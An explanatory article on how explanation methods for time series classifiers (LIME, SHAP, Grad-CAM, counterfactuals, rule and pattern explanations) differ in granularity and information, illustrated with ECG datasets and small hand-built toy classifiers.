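# Explaining time series classifiers: local and global explanations, and how much of a sequence they show

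## Time series classifiers, and local, class-level and global explanations

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the temperature of an engine every minute or the voltage on a patient's chest 500 times a second. Time series classification assigns such a sequence to one of a fixed set of classes, such as whether an engine is working or failing, or whether a heartbeat is normal or abnormal. Neural networks do this well, but they combine so many numbers in so many steps that a person cannot follow how they reached a classification. Explanation methods try to make this understandable. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, found that research on explaining time series classifiers picked up only around 2019, and they suspect that work on explaining AI has focused more on images.

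### The table and the classifier

A series is a table X with T rows and D columns. Each row is a time step, or position in the sequence, and each column is a channel, or quantity that the sensors record. The entry x(t, d) is the value at step t on channel d. A univariate series has one channel, and a multivariate series has several. A window is a run of consecutive time steps, and the values inside it form a subsequence. Some papers swap the rows and columns, or call the channels dimensions, variables or features.

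A classifier is a function f that takes the table X and returns a probability for each of C classes, f(X) = (p₁, …, p_C). The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Training adjusts f on a set of series that people have already labelled.

The electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard recording has twelve channels, called leads. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, released 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients. Each lasts ten seconds at 500 measurements per second, so T is 5,000, D is 12, and one recording is a table of 60,000 numbers. Up to two cardiologists annotated each recording with statements from a standard list of 71. The diagnostic statements fall into five broad classes: normal, myocardial infarction (heart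 attack), conduction disturbance, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), and changes in the part of the beat when the muscle recovers. *ECG-image-database* gives slightly lower counts for the current version of PTB-XL, 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, with 9,514 in the normal class and 2,649 in the hypertrophy class. The five class counts add up to 27,765, more than the number of recordings, because one recording can belong to several classes. A classifier for all five classes therefore needs a separate probability for each, and these need not sum to one.

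Many experiments use a simpler task with two classes. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 3,316 of these recordings to distinguish healthy hearts from those with right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the heart's right side. The network classified about 97% of the test recordings correctly, but it outputs only two probabilities, with no indication of which leads or moments produced them.

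### Why a highlighted signal is hard to read

The most common way to supply that indication is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Software usually draws the scores as a heat map, with warm colours on the parts that contributed most. The technique came from image classification, where the results are easy to interpret. If a heat map highlights the comb in a photograph of a rooster, anyone can see what the model used and judge whether it makes sense. Theissler and colleagues contrast this example with a sensor signal, which often means nothing to a viewer without training in the field. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, attribute the difference to habit: people understand a photograph or a sentence at once, but even sound, which they hear all day, is unfamiliar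 to them as a curve.

Some time series are easier for people to interpret than others. In an ECG, cardiologists have well-defined shapes to look for, such as the "M" that right bundle branch block typically produces in lead V1. The waveform of a spoken digit is much harder to interpret, and Peter and colleagues note that even specialists see little in it.

Even in a favourable case, a heat map can be hard to interpret. Suppose the heat map of an ECG highlights the T-wave, the bump at the end of each beat. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signal or noise?* that the model might be responding to the bump's height, its shape, or the QT interval, which is the time from the start of the main spike to the end of the T-wave. A doctor would draw different conclusions from each. Heat maps also cannot show combinations of features, because they score each place separately. For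 example, a raised ST segment (the stretch just before the T-wave) in leads V2 and V3 can be harmless, but it becomes a warning sign when certain changes accompany it elsewhere. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated such maps at 0.66 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3.

Sometimes the property a classifier relies on has no location in time. To show this, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small network by hand. Its inputs are plain waves, which oscillate about once a second in one class and about four times a second in the other. One filter lets through only oscillations slower than 2.5 per second, the other only faster ones, and the network averages the output of each. Because they designed every part, they knew the complete explanation, which is that the model measures how much slow and how much fast oscillation the signal contains.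 A heat map over time steps marked points at regular intervals along the wave, and a reader could hardly guess from these what the model measures. When they scored frequencies instead, the map highlighted the one-per-second component for the first class and the four-per-second component for the second.

*Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviews ways of laying heat maps over line plots and concludes that even experts struggle with them. One reason is that a high attribution score is often next to a score near zero, although a sensible model is not expected to have memorized isolated time steps.

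### One series, one class, the whole model

A heat map of one patient's ECG is a local explanation because it explains the prediction for a single series. A class-level explanation describes what the model generally relies on when it assigns a given class, such as the ECG features it uses to classify patients as having a heart attack. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset and may consist of one class-level explanation per class. Some methods compute more than one of these. *CAFO* (2024), for example, has one measure for a channel's overall importance and a separate one for its importance to each class.

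A local explanation that highlights a burst of electrical noise gives the doctor a reason to distrust that one diagnosis. A single recording cannot show whether the model treats noise as a sign of heart attacks in general, which is a class-level question. Most methods for time series give only local explanations. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes global methods as comparatively sparse and mostly tied to particular kinds of model. Global methods are sparse partly because the same pattern can appear earlier or last longer in one series than in another, and a method has to recognise it as the same pattern before it can generalise about it.

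*A Performance-Explainability Framework to Benchmark Machine Learning Methods* (Fauvel, Masson and Fromont, 2020) uses "granularity" for whether an explanation is local, global or available in both forms. Other papers use the word for the size of the pieces that receive scores. *PAX-TS* (2025), which presents a method for explaining forecasts, describes a rival method as having lower granularity because it scores whole segments (the windows into which a method cuts the series) rather than single time steps. Below, "granularity" has only the first meaning, and "unit" means the piece of input that an explanation scores or shows, which may be a single value, a time step, a segment or a pattern. "Local" and "global" also have a second use. In *CoLaX* (2026), a local pattern is a short stretch of one series and the global context is the rest of that series, which can change what the stretch means.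 Both are part of a local explanation in the sense used here.

### Faithfulness and fill-in values

Some models are explainable by design, meaning that their own computation provides the explanation. A short decision tree is one example. Another is the ridge classifier, a linear model that multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so each product shows what its value contributed. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) contrasts the ridge classifier with two stronger but opaque classifiers, a deep network and a method named ROCKET. These need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Models that are explainable by design can be less accurate. Fauvel and colleagues compared three classifiers using published results on 35 public datasets, and the only one that a person could easily follow was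 also the least accurate.

The faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation is how closely it matches what the model computes, which is easily confused with whether the explanation looks right. Peter and colleagues ran one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, on their bundle-branch-block classifier with two software packages and identical settings. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of −0.14 over 443 test recordings, and the correlation did not exceed 0.5 in any recording. In the example they plotted, only one package highlighted the "M" in lead V1. That package is not necessarily the faithful one, because a cardiologist would look at the "M" but the network may have relied on something else.

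A more direct test is to alter the highlighted values and see how the prediction changes. Arends and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods this way on ECG classifiers. They altered the 30% of values with the highest scores and measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it. The AUROC started above 0.95 and fell to about 0.50, which is chance level, when they used the scores from a method named SmoothGrad, so the classifiers did depend on the values SmoothGrad had picked. With GradCAM's scores, it fell only to 0.92. But SmoothGrad did badly on another of their tests, because its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Passing one test is therefore not very strong evidence that a method is faithful.

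Tampering also requires choosing what to put in place of the original values, because a classifier needs a full table and a method cannot simply delete a window. Papers usually call this fill-in value the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that choosing it amounts to defining what a feature's absence means. Zero is the usual default, but it can mislead even in images, where zero is black and black can be part of the picture. Schlegel and Keim consider it hard to define a value without information for time series, and list zero, the inverse of the original value and the mean among the substitutes in use. If researchers have standardised each series, which shifts its average to zero, the zero and mean substitutes are the same.

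A poor fill-in value can invalidate the test. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, compared tests of this kind class by class and found that they could work well for one class and barely work for another. They suggest this is because a classifier may have learned to associate a value such as zero with a particular class. Writing zeros over the important part of a series from that class would then strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it.

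### A made-up example: the pulse detector

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a network trained on real ECGs, so it is hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Researchers therefore often use artificial data. For example, in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted pulses, level shifts and other shapes at known places in random noise. The location of the informative part of the series is then known, but the trained network may still use that part in an unexpected way. Using an artificial model as well removes this uncertainty.

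The pulse detector is a model of this kind. It classifies series of 100 time steps and two channels, 200 values in all, as "pulse" or "no pulse". If any value on channel 1 exceeds 0.5, it gives "pulse" a probability of 1. Otherwise it gives "no pulse" a probability of 1. The example series is 1 on channel 1 at steps 61 to 80 and 0 everywhere else, so 20 values exceed the threshold and the model outputs "pulse".

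The local explanation is that the model returned "pulse" for this series because the values on channel 1 at steps 61 to 80 exceed 0.5. The global explanation is that the model returns "pulse" for any series with at least one value above 0.5 on channel 1, at any step, and "no pulse" for every other series. It includes a class-level explanation for each class. It also shows that steps 61 to 80 have no special status and that a spike at step 5 would also have produced "pulse", which no local explanation of this series could establish.

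The choice of fill-in value affects what the test shows. Overwriting steps 61 to 80 with 0 changes the output to "no pulse", and so does overwriting them with the average of channel 1, which is 20/100 = 0.2. Overwriting them with 0.6 changes nothing, because 0.6 is also above the threshold, and someone who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the window did not matter. Zeros fail for a series that the model labels "no pulse", because overwriting any or all of the table with them leaves the output the same, even though the output depends on every value of channel 1 staying at or below 0.5.

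Choosing an explanation means deciding what information it should contain and how much of the sequence it must show to convey that information. The local explanation above contains a channel, a window and a threshold, while a heat map of the same prediction would contain 200 scores and no threshold. Steps 61 to 80 account for the prediction, but any one of those steps would also account for it, because a single value above 0.5 is enough for the model to return "pulse".

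## What kinds of information an explanation can carry

The pulse detector's heat map and its explanation in words contain different information. Fauvel and colleagues proposed a framework that names and ranks such differences.

The framework has six components, each matching a question a user might ask before relying on a prediction. Performance is the model's accuracy compared with other models on the same task, graded as best, similar or below. Comprehensibility is whether a person can follow the model itself ("white-box") or not ("black-box"). A decision tree usually counts as white-box, but not if it has a hundred levels. Granularity is whether the explanation is global, local or both. Faithfulness is imperfect if the explanation comes from a surrogate (a simpler model that imitates the original) and perfect otherwise. User category is who can use the explanation: machine learning experts,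 experts in the application field, or anyone.

The remaining component, information type, has three broad levels. The lowest, importance, is the relative contribution of each variable to the prediction. The next, patterns, consists of small combinations of symbols with a fixed meaning, such as "high value on channel 2". The highest, causal, consists of rules. Fauvel and colleagues put rules at the top because they consider causal and counterfactual rules closest to the way people reason. For multivariate time series, they divide importance into three categories and patterns into four, which makes eight categories with the causal one.

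### Eight categories for one heart recording

Fauvel and colleagues illustrate all eight categories with the same recording, an ECG of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that starts in the heart's upper chambers. The recording has two channels and lasts five seconds at 128 measurements per second, so it contains 640 time steps and 1,280 values. Its class is "non-terminating"; the other classes are episodes that stop immediately or within about a minute. Fauvel and colleagues wrote the eight explanations themselves and describe them as "assumptive rather than validated". The explanations show the form of each category and are not findings about atrial fibrillation.

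The lowest category, "features", covers only which channels matter, for example that channel 2 matters more to the prediction than channel 1. "Features and time" adds the time steps, for example that later steps matter more than earlier ones. "Features, time and values" also includes the values that distinguish a class, for example that the most important steps are those where channel 2 is above 0.15.

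The pattern categories differ in whether they combine channels and whether they include order. An itemset is an unordered group of values. A single-channel itemset might be a value above 1 and a value below −0.05, both on channel 1. A multichannel itemset might combine a value above 1 on channel 1 with a value above 0.15 on channel 2. A sequence is an ordered group. A single-channel sequence might be a value above 1 on channel 1 followed by one below −0.05 on the same channel. A multichannel sequence might be a value above 1 on channel 1 followed by high values on channel 2 that rise for one second.

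Explanations in the causal category turn a pattern into a rule, such as "if channel 1 has a value above 1 and channel 2 has high values that rise for one second, then the series belongs to the non-terminating class."

### What order adds

A small artificial model shows how much the category matters. It classifies series with 100 time steps and two channels, which are 0 everywhere except for a pulse (ten steps at 1) on channel 1 and a dip (ten steps at −1) on channel 2. The pulse and the dip can occur anywhere but do not overlap. The pulse comes first in class A and second in class B. The model finds the first value above 0.5 on channel 1 and the first value below −0.5 on channel 2. It outputs A if the pulse value comes earlier and B if the dip value does, each with probability 1. If either value is missing, it outputs "neither".

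Series A has its pulse at steps 21 to 30 and its dip at steps 61 to 70, and series B has them the other way round. One simple way to measure importance is to overwrite part of the series with zeros and see how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Overwriting channel 1 removes the pulse, so the output becomes "neither", the probability falls from 1 to 0, and channel 1 scores 1. Channel 2 also scores 1, because overwriting it removes the dip. Overwriting both channels one ten-step segment at a time gives steps 21 to 30 and steps 61 to 70 a score of 1 each, and the other eight segments score 0. Series A and series B get the same scores.

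| Category | Explanation of series A | Explanation of series B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Both channels score 1 | Same |
| Features and time | Also: steps 21–30 and 61–70 score 1 | Same |
| Features, time and values | Also: channel 1 above 0.5, channel 2 below −0.5 | Same |
| Single-channel itemsets | Channel 1 above 0.5; separately, channel 2 below −0.5 | Same |
| Multichannel itemsets | Channel 1 above 0.5 together with channel 2 below −0.5 | Same |
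| Single-channel sequences | As for single-channel itemsets, because each channel has only one event | Same |
| Multichannel sequences | Channel 1 above 0.5, then channel 2 below −0.5 | Channel 2 below −0.5, then channel 1 above 0.5 |

A finer heat map, with a score for each channel in each segment, would differ between the two series because the highlighted cells swap channels. A reader could see which event came earlier, but not that the order mattered. A model that outputs "both present" whenever a series contains a pulse and a dip, in any order, would have the same heat map for series A as the order-dependent model, because removing either event changes its output too.

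The table also shows that a category does not always carry all the information in the categories ranked below it. Single-channel sequences rank above multichannel itemsets, but unlike those itemsets, they cannot express that a pulse on one channel and a dip on the other must occur in the same series. Multichannel itemsets, however, cannot distinguish a rise followed by a fall from a fall followed by a rise. The top category can also lose information. Fauvel and colleagues join the two conditions of their example rule with "&", which has no order. In that form, the rule for class A would be "if channel 1 exceeds 0.5 and channel 2 falls below −0.5, then A", which is false because series B meets both conditions. The rule is correct only if it includes the order, which it takes from the multichannel sequence.

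### Three classifiers in the framework

Fauvel and colleagues applied the framework to the best classifier from each of three families. The first is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new series the label of the most similar training series. It measures similarity with dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that stretches and compresses the time axis to line up similar shapes. The second, WEASEL+MUSE, turns windows of the series into discrete "words", counts them, and feeds the counts to a linear classifier. The third, MLSTM-FCN, is a deep neural network. The last two are black boxes, so the researchers paired them with SHAP, an attribution method that works with any model.

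| Component | DTW nearest neighbour | WEASEL+MUSE with SHAP | MLSTM-FCN with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Below | Similar | Best |
| Comprehensibility | White-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Granularity | Local | Global and local | Global and local |
| Information type | Features and time | Features and time | Features and time |
| Faithfulness | Perfect | Imperfect | Imperfect |
| User category | Domain expert | Domain expert | Domain expert |

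All three reach only the second of the eight categories. Fauvel and colleagues therefore recommend MLSTM-FCN with SHAP, on average, for users who don't need a white-box model or perfect faithfulness. They also call for new classifiers with more informative explanations.

The nearest-neighbour explanation and SHAP share a grade, but their rankings mean very different things. The explanation for the nearest-neighbour classifier ranks channels and time steps by their distance from the matching series, largest first, so the top of the list shows where the two series are least alike, which counts against the match. SHAP's highest scores mark what contributed most to the prediction. A doctor who read both lists in the same way would misunderstand one of them.

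### Problems with the ranking

"Causal" is a misleading name for the top category. Fauvel and colleagues mean that certain variables cause the model's prediction, which is a claim about the model, not the heart. They also point out that machine learning usually relies on statistical associations and does not reveal causal relationships among the variables. An if-then rule is enough to qualify for the category, even if nobody has changed the variables to check their effect on the prediction. For example, *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) presents a method that extracts rules from post-hoc attributions. If an attribution highlights the wrong window, the rule will describe that window too, so its higher rank does not make it better supported.

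In *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) alter an interval of a series in one of four ways and check whether the predicted class changes. They can scale the interval (multiply its values by a constant), warp it (stretch or compress it in time), add random noise to it, or slice it out and discard the rest of the series. They say an interval has a causal impact on the classifier if one of these changes is likely to alter the prediction. In the GunPoint dataset, which records hand movements, the two classes can differ in how fast the signal rises. In the Coffee dataset, the curves for Arabica and Robusta have similar shapes but differ in height over some intervals.

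This approach provides information that an ordinary importance score lacks. For the pulse detector, multiplying the pulse by 0.4 lowers its height from 1 to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the output changes to "no pulse". Stretching the pulse to twice its length doesn't change the output. Together, the tests show that the model responds to the pulse's height and not its duration. A heat map that highlights a T-wave doesn't distinguish between these two properties. Under the framework, the result would still count as importance, because it consists of intervals and how much they matter.

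Counterfactuals, altered versions of a series that the model puts in a different class, have no category, which is odd because Fauvel and colleagues name counterfactual rules among the most valuable kinds of information. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) treats them as a separate family. The usual formulation looks for an altered series X′ that minimises a weighted sum of two terms. One is small when the model assigns X′ to the desired class, and the other is the distance between X′ and the original X. Many methods also try to change as few values as possible and to avoid impossible series. Schlegel and Seidl sort the methods into six groups by how they produce X′: optimisation, evolutionary search, borrowing from real examples, searching a compressed representation of the data, editing segments, and hybrids. Native Guide borrows from real examples by finding a similar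 series from another class and copying its most important subsequence into the original.

A counterfactual can show that order matters without naming a pattern. Moving the pulse in series A after the dip makes the model output B. The smallest change that produces B is much less helpful. It sets a single value on channel 2 to −0.6 at step 10, which works because the model now detects its first value below −0.5 before the pulse. No real series of class B contains a one-step dip, so this counterfactual exposes a weakness in the model but shows little about how the classes differ. Schlegel and Seidl describe the same problem with an ECG counterfactual that introduces an abrupt peak.

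The framework also has no category for whole series used as examples. The most natural explanation for a nearest-neighbour classifier is the neighbour itself, as when a patient's recording receives its label because it most resembles another recording. Without such a category, only the ranking of distances is left as an explanation. The framework also lacks a category for prototypes, which Theissler and colleagues define as series that represent a group of others with the same predicted class.

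The category of an explanation sometimes depends on how a person interprets it. *XEM* (2020) presents a classifier, also by Fauvel, that bases its decision on one time window and shows that window as its explanation. On the atrial fibrillation recording above, it chose a one-second window and gave the correct class a probability of 94.6%. Both the XEM paper and the framework paper rank this explanation as a single-channel sequence. But the classifier returns only a window, here covering both channels, which narrows the search for a pattern without identifying one. The researchers noticed an unusual steady rise on channel 2, and someone else might notice a different feature.

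Ratings for values can also depend on how an explanation is drawn. Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *XCM*, trained a network to detect when dairy cows are fertile from four days of body temperature and six measures of activity. They explained one prediction with Grad-CAM, an attribution method for convolutional networks, and plotted the scores alongside the measurements, so a reader could see that the cow had been overactive on the day in question. Fauvel and colleagues rated this explanation as showing features, time and values, but rated SHAP on a rival network as showing only features and time. The SHAP scores could have been plotted alongside the same measurements, so the difference in rating comes from the drawing. A plot of one cow also does not meet the category's definition, which asks for the values that distinguish each class.

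They also rated Grad-CAM "perfect" for faithfulness, partly because it takes its scores from the network itself rather than a surrogate. That does little to guarantee faithfulness. In tests by Arends and colleagues, altering the values that Grad-CAM scored highest barely affected ECG classifiers, although those were different networks.

All eight categories also assume that a model relies on something with a place in time or a particular channel. Kechris and colleagues' hand-built frequency-measuring network is an exception, and trained networks can be exceptions too. Peter and colleagues trained a network to tell female from male speakers using 1,200 recordings of the word "nine", and it classified every test recording correctly. They then explained two predictions with DFT-LRP, which can score either time steps or frequencies. Again, only the frequency scores were informative. They were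 highest where voices differ in pitch, which is typically 165 to 255 vibrations per second for women and 90 to 155 for men. "This recording has strong components between 165 and 255 vibrations per second" is a clear explanation, but it fits none of the categories because it is not about any time step. Of the 51 methods in the six software packages that Peter and colleagues reviewed, only DFT-LRP could produce such explanations.

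### Other ways to sort explanations

Theissler and colleagues sort explanations by how much of the series they use. Time-point explanations give every value a score. Subsequence explanations identify shorter stretches, which may be exact excerpts from a series or learned shapes that need not appear exactly in any series. The most common learned shapes are shapelets, short subsequences whose presence or absence helps to distinguish classes. Instance-based explanations use a whole series, as a prototype, a counterfactual or statistics computed over its full length. A final group, "others", contains decision rules, formulas in temporal logic (a notation for statements about the order of events), and graphs of Granger causality, which show whether the past of one signal helps to predict another.

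This taxonomy includes prototypes and counterfactuals, but it moves rules from the top of a ranking to the "others" group. It also ignores the distinction between itemsets and sequences, which matters for the model that depends on order. A multivariate shapelet, as Theissler and colleagues define it, consists of one subsequence per channel, all aligned and of equal length. To capture the pulse and dip in series A, it would have to span the 50 steps from 21 to 70. It would then fit only series with the same gap between the two events, although the gap can vary. A formula from the "others" group can allow for different gaps by stating that channel 1 exceeds 0.5 at some point and channel 2 later falls below −0.5.

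Some methods do not fit neatly into the groups. LEFTIST cuts a series into segments and scores each one. Theissler and colleagues describe it as between time points and subsequences but file it under time points. LASTS returns both shapelet rules and artificial example series, some of them in a different class. Theissler and colleagues group it with the shapelet methods, while Schlegel and Seidl list it as a counterfactual method. Each label fits part of its output, which suggests that a taxonomy should sort explanations rather than methods. Nguyen and colleagues still used the three-way split in 2025, placing six of twelve local methods under time points, three under subsequences and three under instances.

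More recent reviews often sort methods by how they compute an explanation. Peter and colleagues count 25 methods that use gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input value), 16 that alter the input and observe the output, 4 that produce counterfactuals and 6 others. *EXCODER* (2026) has groups for gradients, altered inputs and attention, a component of some networks that weights parts of the input. These groupings help with choosing software, since some methods need access to the model's internals, but they are less useful for working out what a reader will learn. Methods that use gradients or altered inputs usually produce the same kind of explanation, a table with one score per channel and time step, whereas "counterfactual" refers to the kind of explanation and not to how it is computed.

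*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) instead distinguishes flat tables of scores from explanations that break a prediction down into structured concepts. It counts even fairly sophisticated methods as flat, including Dynamask, which encourages neighbouring time steps to receive similar scores. The concern is that these methods calculate the scores better without changing what the scores can express. According to *CoLaX*, research has increasingly moved from scores for single points towards subsequences and patterns of change over time.

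An explanation can combine scores with a counterfactual. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) defines them as two linked problems. The attribution problem is to find the part of a series that explains its prediction. The counterfactual problem is to find the smallest change to that part that produces a chosen other class. This works well for the pulse detector. The attribution selects steps 61 to 80 on channel 1, and lowering those values to 0.5 gives "no pulse".

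Restricting a counterfactual to the parts of a series that an attribution selects can fail when order matters. Suppose the attribution for series A selects only the pulse in channel 1 (steps 21 to 30) and the dip in channel 2 (steps 61 to 70), the only places where overwriting with zeros had any effect. Whatever values the counterfactual puts there, a dip can never come before a pulse, so the counterfactual cannot produce class B without also changing a part of the series that scored zero.

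## Scoring time steps, channels and segments

The simplest way to compute an attribution is to overwrite one part of a series at a time, as was done for series A. This fails on the pulse detector. Overwriting one of the 20 raised values with zero leaves the other 19 above the threshold, so the output does not change. All 200 values in the table score 0, which wrongly suggests that none of them matter.

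The best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, avoid this by hiding many parts at once, in different combinations. Both divide the input into units and represent each altered series as z = (z₁, …, zₙ), where zᵢ is 1 if unit i keeps its original values and 0 if it gets fill-in values.

### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", where "model-agnostic" means that it works with any classifier. Its premise, as Skandali (2026) explains in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, is that a simple model can imitate a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. LIME draws rows of ones and zeros at random, builds the altered series for each row and records the classifier's output. It then fits a linear model to those outputs:

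g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

LIME finds the model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the error of g in imitating the classifier f, and π makes altered series count for more the closer they are to the original. Ω penalises complexity, which keeps most of g's weights at zero. The nonzero weights are the explanation.

LIME would also find nothing in the pulse detector if it scored single values. If each value is removed with probability 0.5, all 20 raised values disappear together in about one altered series in a million. With 1,000 altered series, the detector would almost certainly output "pulse" every time, and the best linear fit to a constant output has weights of zero. LIME works much better with segments. Cutting each channel into ten-step segments gives 20 units, two of which contain the pulse, and both are removed in about a quarter of the altered series. If all altered series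 count equally, each of the two segments gets a weight of about 0.5.

### The Shapley value

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the same kind of linear model but takes its weights from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the units are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the probability of the predicted class when the units in the set S have their original values and all others have fill-in values. The score of unit i is

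φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. One way to read the formula is to start with a series made entirely of fill-in values and restore the units one by one in random order. The second bracket is the change in the output when unit i returns. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the units in S return before it. The Shapley value is therefore the average change over all orders.

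With zeros as fill-in values, the pulse detector's output switches to "pulse" as soon as one raised value is restored. Each of the 20 raised values is equally likely to be restored first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/20 = 0.05, and the other 180 values score 0. The scores add up to 1, which is the increase in the probability of "pulse" from the all-zero series to the original. Skandali calls this property local accuracy. The Shapley value is the only linear explanation of this form that satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that absent units score zero. The second, consistency, is that a unit's score doesn't fall when the model changes in a way that never reduces the unit's contribution.

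Shapley values can rarely be calculated exactly, because n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any classifier, estimates them by fitting a weighted linear model to a random sample of altered series, much as LIME does.

### The choice of unit

Scoring whole segments reduces the number of units but changes the explanation. The table gives the scores for the pulse detector, with each channel as one row divided into either single values or equal segments.

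| Unit | Overwriting one unit at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 0 everywhere | 0.05 for each of the 20 raised values |
| Ten-step segment | 0 everywhere | 0.5 for steps 61–70 and 0.5 for steps 71–80 |
| 20-step segment | 1 for steps 61–80 | 1 for steps 61–80 |
| 25-step segment | 0 everywhere | 0.5 for steps 51–75 and 0.5 for steps 76–100 |

Every row uses the same model and series. In the last row, one segment contains 15 raised values and the other contains five, but they score the same because one raised value is enough for the model to predict "pulse".

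A heat map also needs a score for each time step. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, point out that giving every step its segment's full score breaks the rule that scores add up. They divide the segment's score by its length instead. For the pulse detector, this recovers 0.05 per step from both a score of 0.5 over ten steps and a score of 1 over 20 steps. It doesn't correct the result for 25-step segments, where 50 steps each get 0.02 although 30 of them are outside the pulse.

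### Grad-CAM and XCM

Grad-CAM leaves the input alone and uses the inside of a convolutional network. Such a network slides filters, which are small tables of weights, along the series. Each filter produces a feature map, a table of numbers that are high where the series matches the filter's pattern. For class c, Grad-CAM gives feature map Aᵏ the weight

wₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y_c / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

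where y_c is the network's score for the class and the derivative is how fast that score rises as the cell rises. The attribution map is then

L = ReLU( Σₖ wₖAᵏ ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. (Methods based on derivatives do not work on the pulse detector, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else.)

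The map has the size of the feature maps, which are often smaller than the input. When they are, software has to stretch the map to fit, which spreads the highlighted area. XCM, the network that Fauvel and colleagues used on dairy cows, avoids this by design. It processes the table of T time steps and D channels in two parallel branches. Filters in the channel branch cover a window of time steps on one channel, so their feature maps still have one column per channel. Filters in the time branch cover the same window on all channels, so their feature maps have a single column. Each branch merges the maps from its 128 filters into one. XCM joins the two results into a table with T rows and D + 1 columns and slides more filters along it. It then averages each resulting map over time and converts the averages into class probabilities.

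A filter 20 steps long fits into a 100-step series in only 81 positions, so the map would be shorter than the series. XCM therefore adds values at the ends of the series (full padding) so every map keeps all T steps. Grad-CAM runs on the first layer of each branch and produces two maps per series. The channel map has a score for every time step on every channel. The time map has one score per time step, which XCM copies across the channels to match the size of the input, so this map cannot show which channel mattered.

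Fauvel and colleagues compared XCM with MTEX-CNN, an earlier network that applies the channel filters first and the time filters to their output, without full padding. They made 20 artificial series with 100 steps and two channels, half for training and half for testing. All were sine waves, but the positive class also had a square signal on channel 1 between steps 60 and 80. Both networks classified all ten test series correctly. To compare the maps, they kept scores above 0.6 and computed the intersection over union, the number of steps in both the highlighted and the true window divided by the number in either. On one positive series, XCM's time map highlighted steps 63 to 76 and scored 0.65, while MTEX-CNN's started at step 68 and scored 0.40. On the channel maps, XCM again scored 0.65, while MTEX-CNN highlighted steps 34 to 83 and scored 0.41.

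A higher cut-off would have narrowed MTEX-CNN's channel map, but Fauvel and colleagues object that the best cut-off might differ between series. Both networks' maps also had high scores at regular intervals on channel 2, which is identical in all series and so cannot help separate the classes. A variant of XCM that applies the two kinds of filter in sequence but keeps full padding gave the same maps as XCM, so XCM's maps are probably sharper because of the padding. The parallel branches seem to improve accuracy instead. Among 11 classifiers on 30 public datasets, XCM had an average rank of 2.3, the variant 5.0 and MTEX-CNN 7.2.

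### Slices, segments and regions

timeXplain (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) adapts SHAP to time series by defining suitable units for it to score. One option is to cut the series into slices of nearly equal length. Another is to split its frequencies into bands and hide a band either with a filter or by replacing it with the same band from another series. A third is to use two units, the mean and the standard deviation of the whole series.

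They applied the slices to GunPoint, in which an actor either draws a gun or only points. For one "gun draw" series, the WEASEL classifier relied mainly on the draw itself, while a classifier based on shapelets relied mostly on the absence of a dip where the actor lowers their arm. The heat map for the shapelet classifier therefore highlights a stretch where nothing notable happens, and readers can interpret it only if they know that other series dip there.

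With too few slices, several separate peaks fall into one slice and share a score, but with too many, the sample of altered series is too small to estimate the scores reliably. Mujkanovic and colleagues used one slice for every five steps, up to 30 slices, and sampled 1,000 of the more than a billion combinations that 30 slices allow. They also warn that time slices are the wrong unit for a classifier that works with frequencies. Hiding a spike still changes the output, because the spike contributes to the frequencies, so the map marks the spike as important even though the classifier does not use its place in time.

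LIMESegment tries to find more natural segment boundaries. According to Skandali, it compares short windows of the series and cuts where the pattern changes. It fills hidden segments with the frequencies that persist throughout the series, which looks more realistic than a flat line. It then fits LIME's linear model, using dynamic time warping to measure how close each altered series is to the original.

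TSHAP, another method in Skandali's review, keeps the calculation cheap by using only two units, one window and everything outside it. The Shapley value of window w then needs four runs of the classifier:

φ(w) = ½ [ f(original) − f(w hidden) + f(only w kept) − f(all hidden) ]

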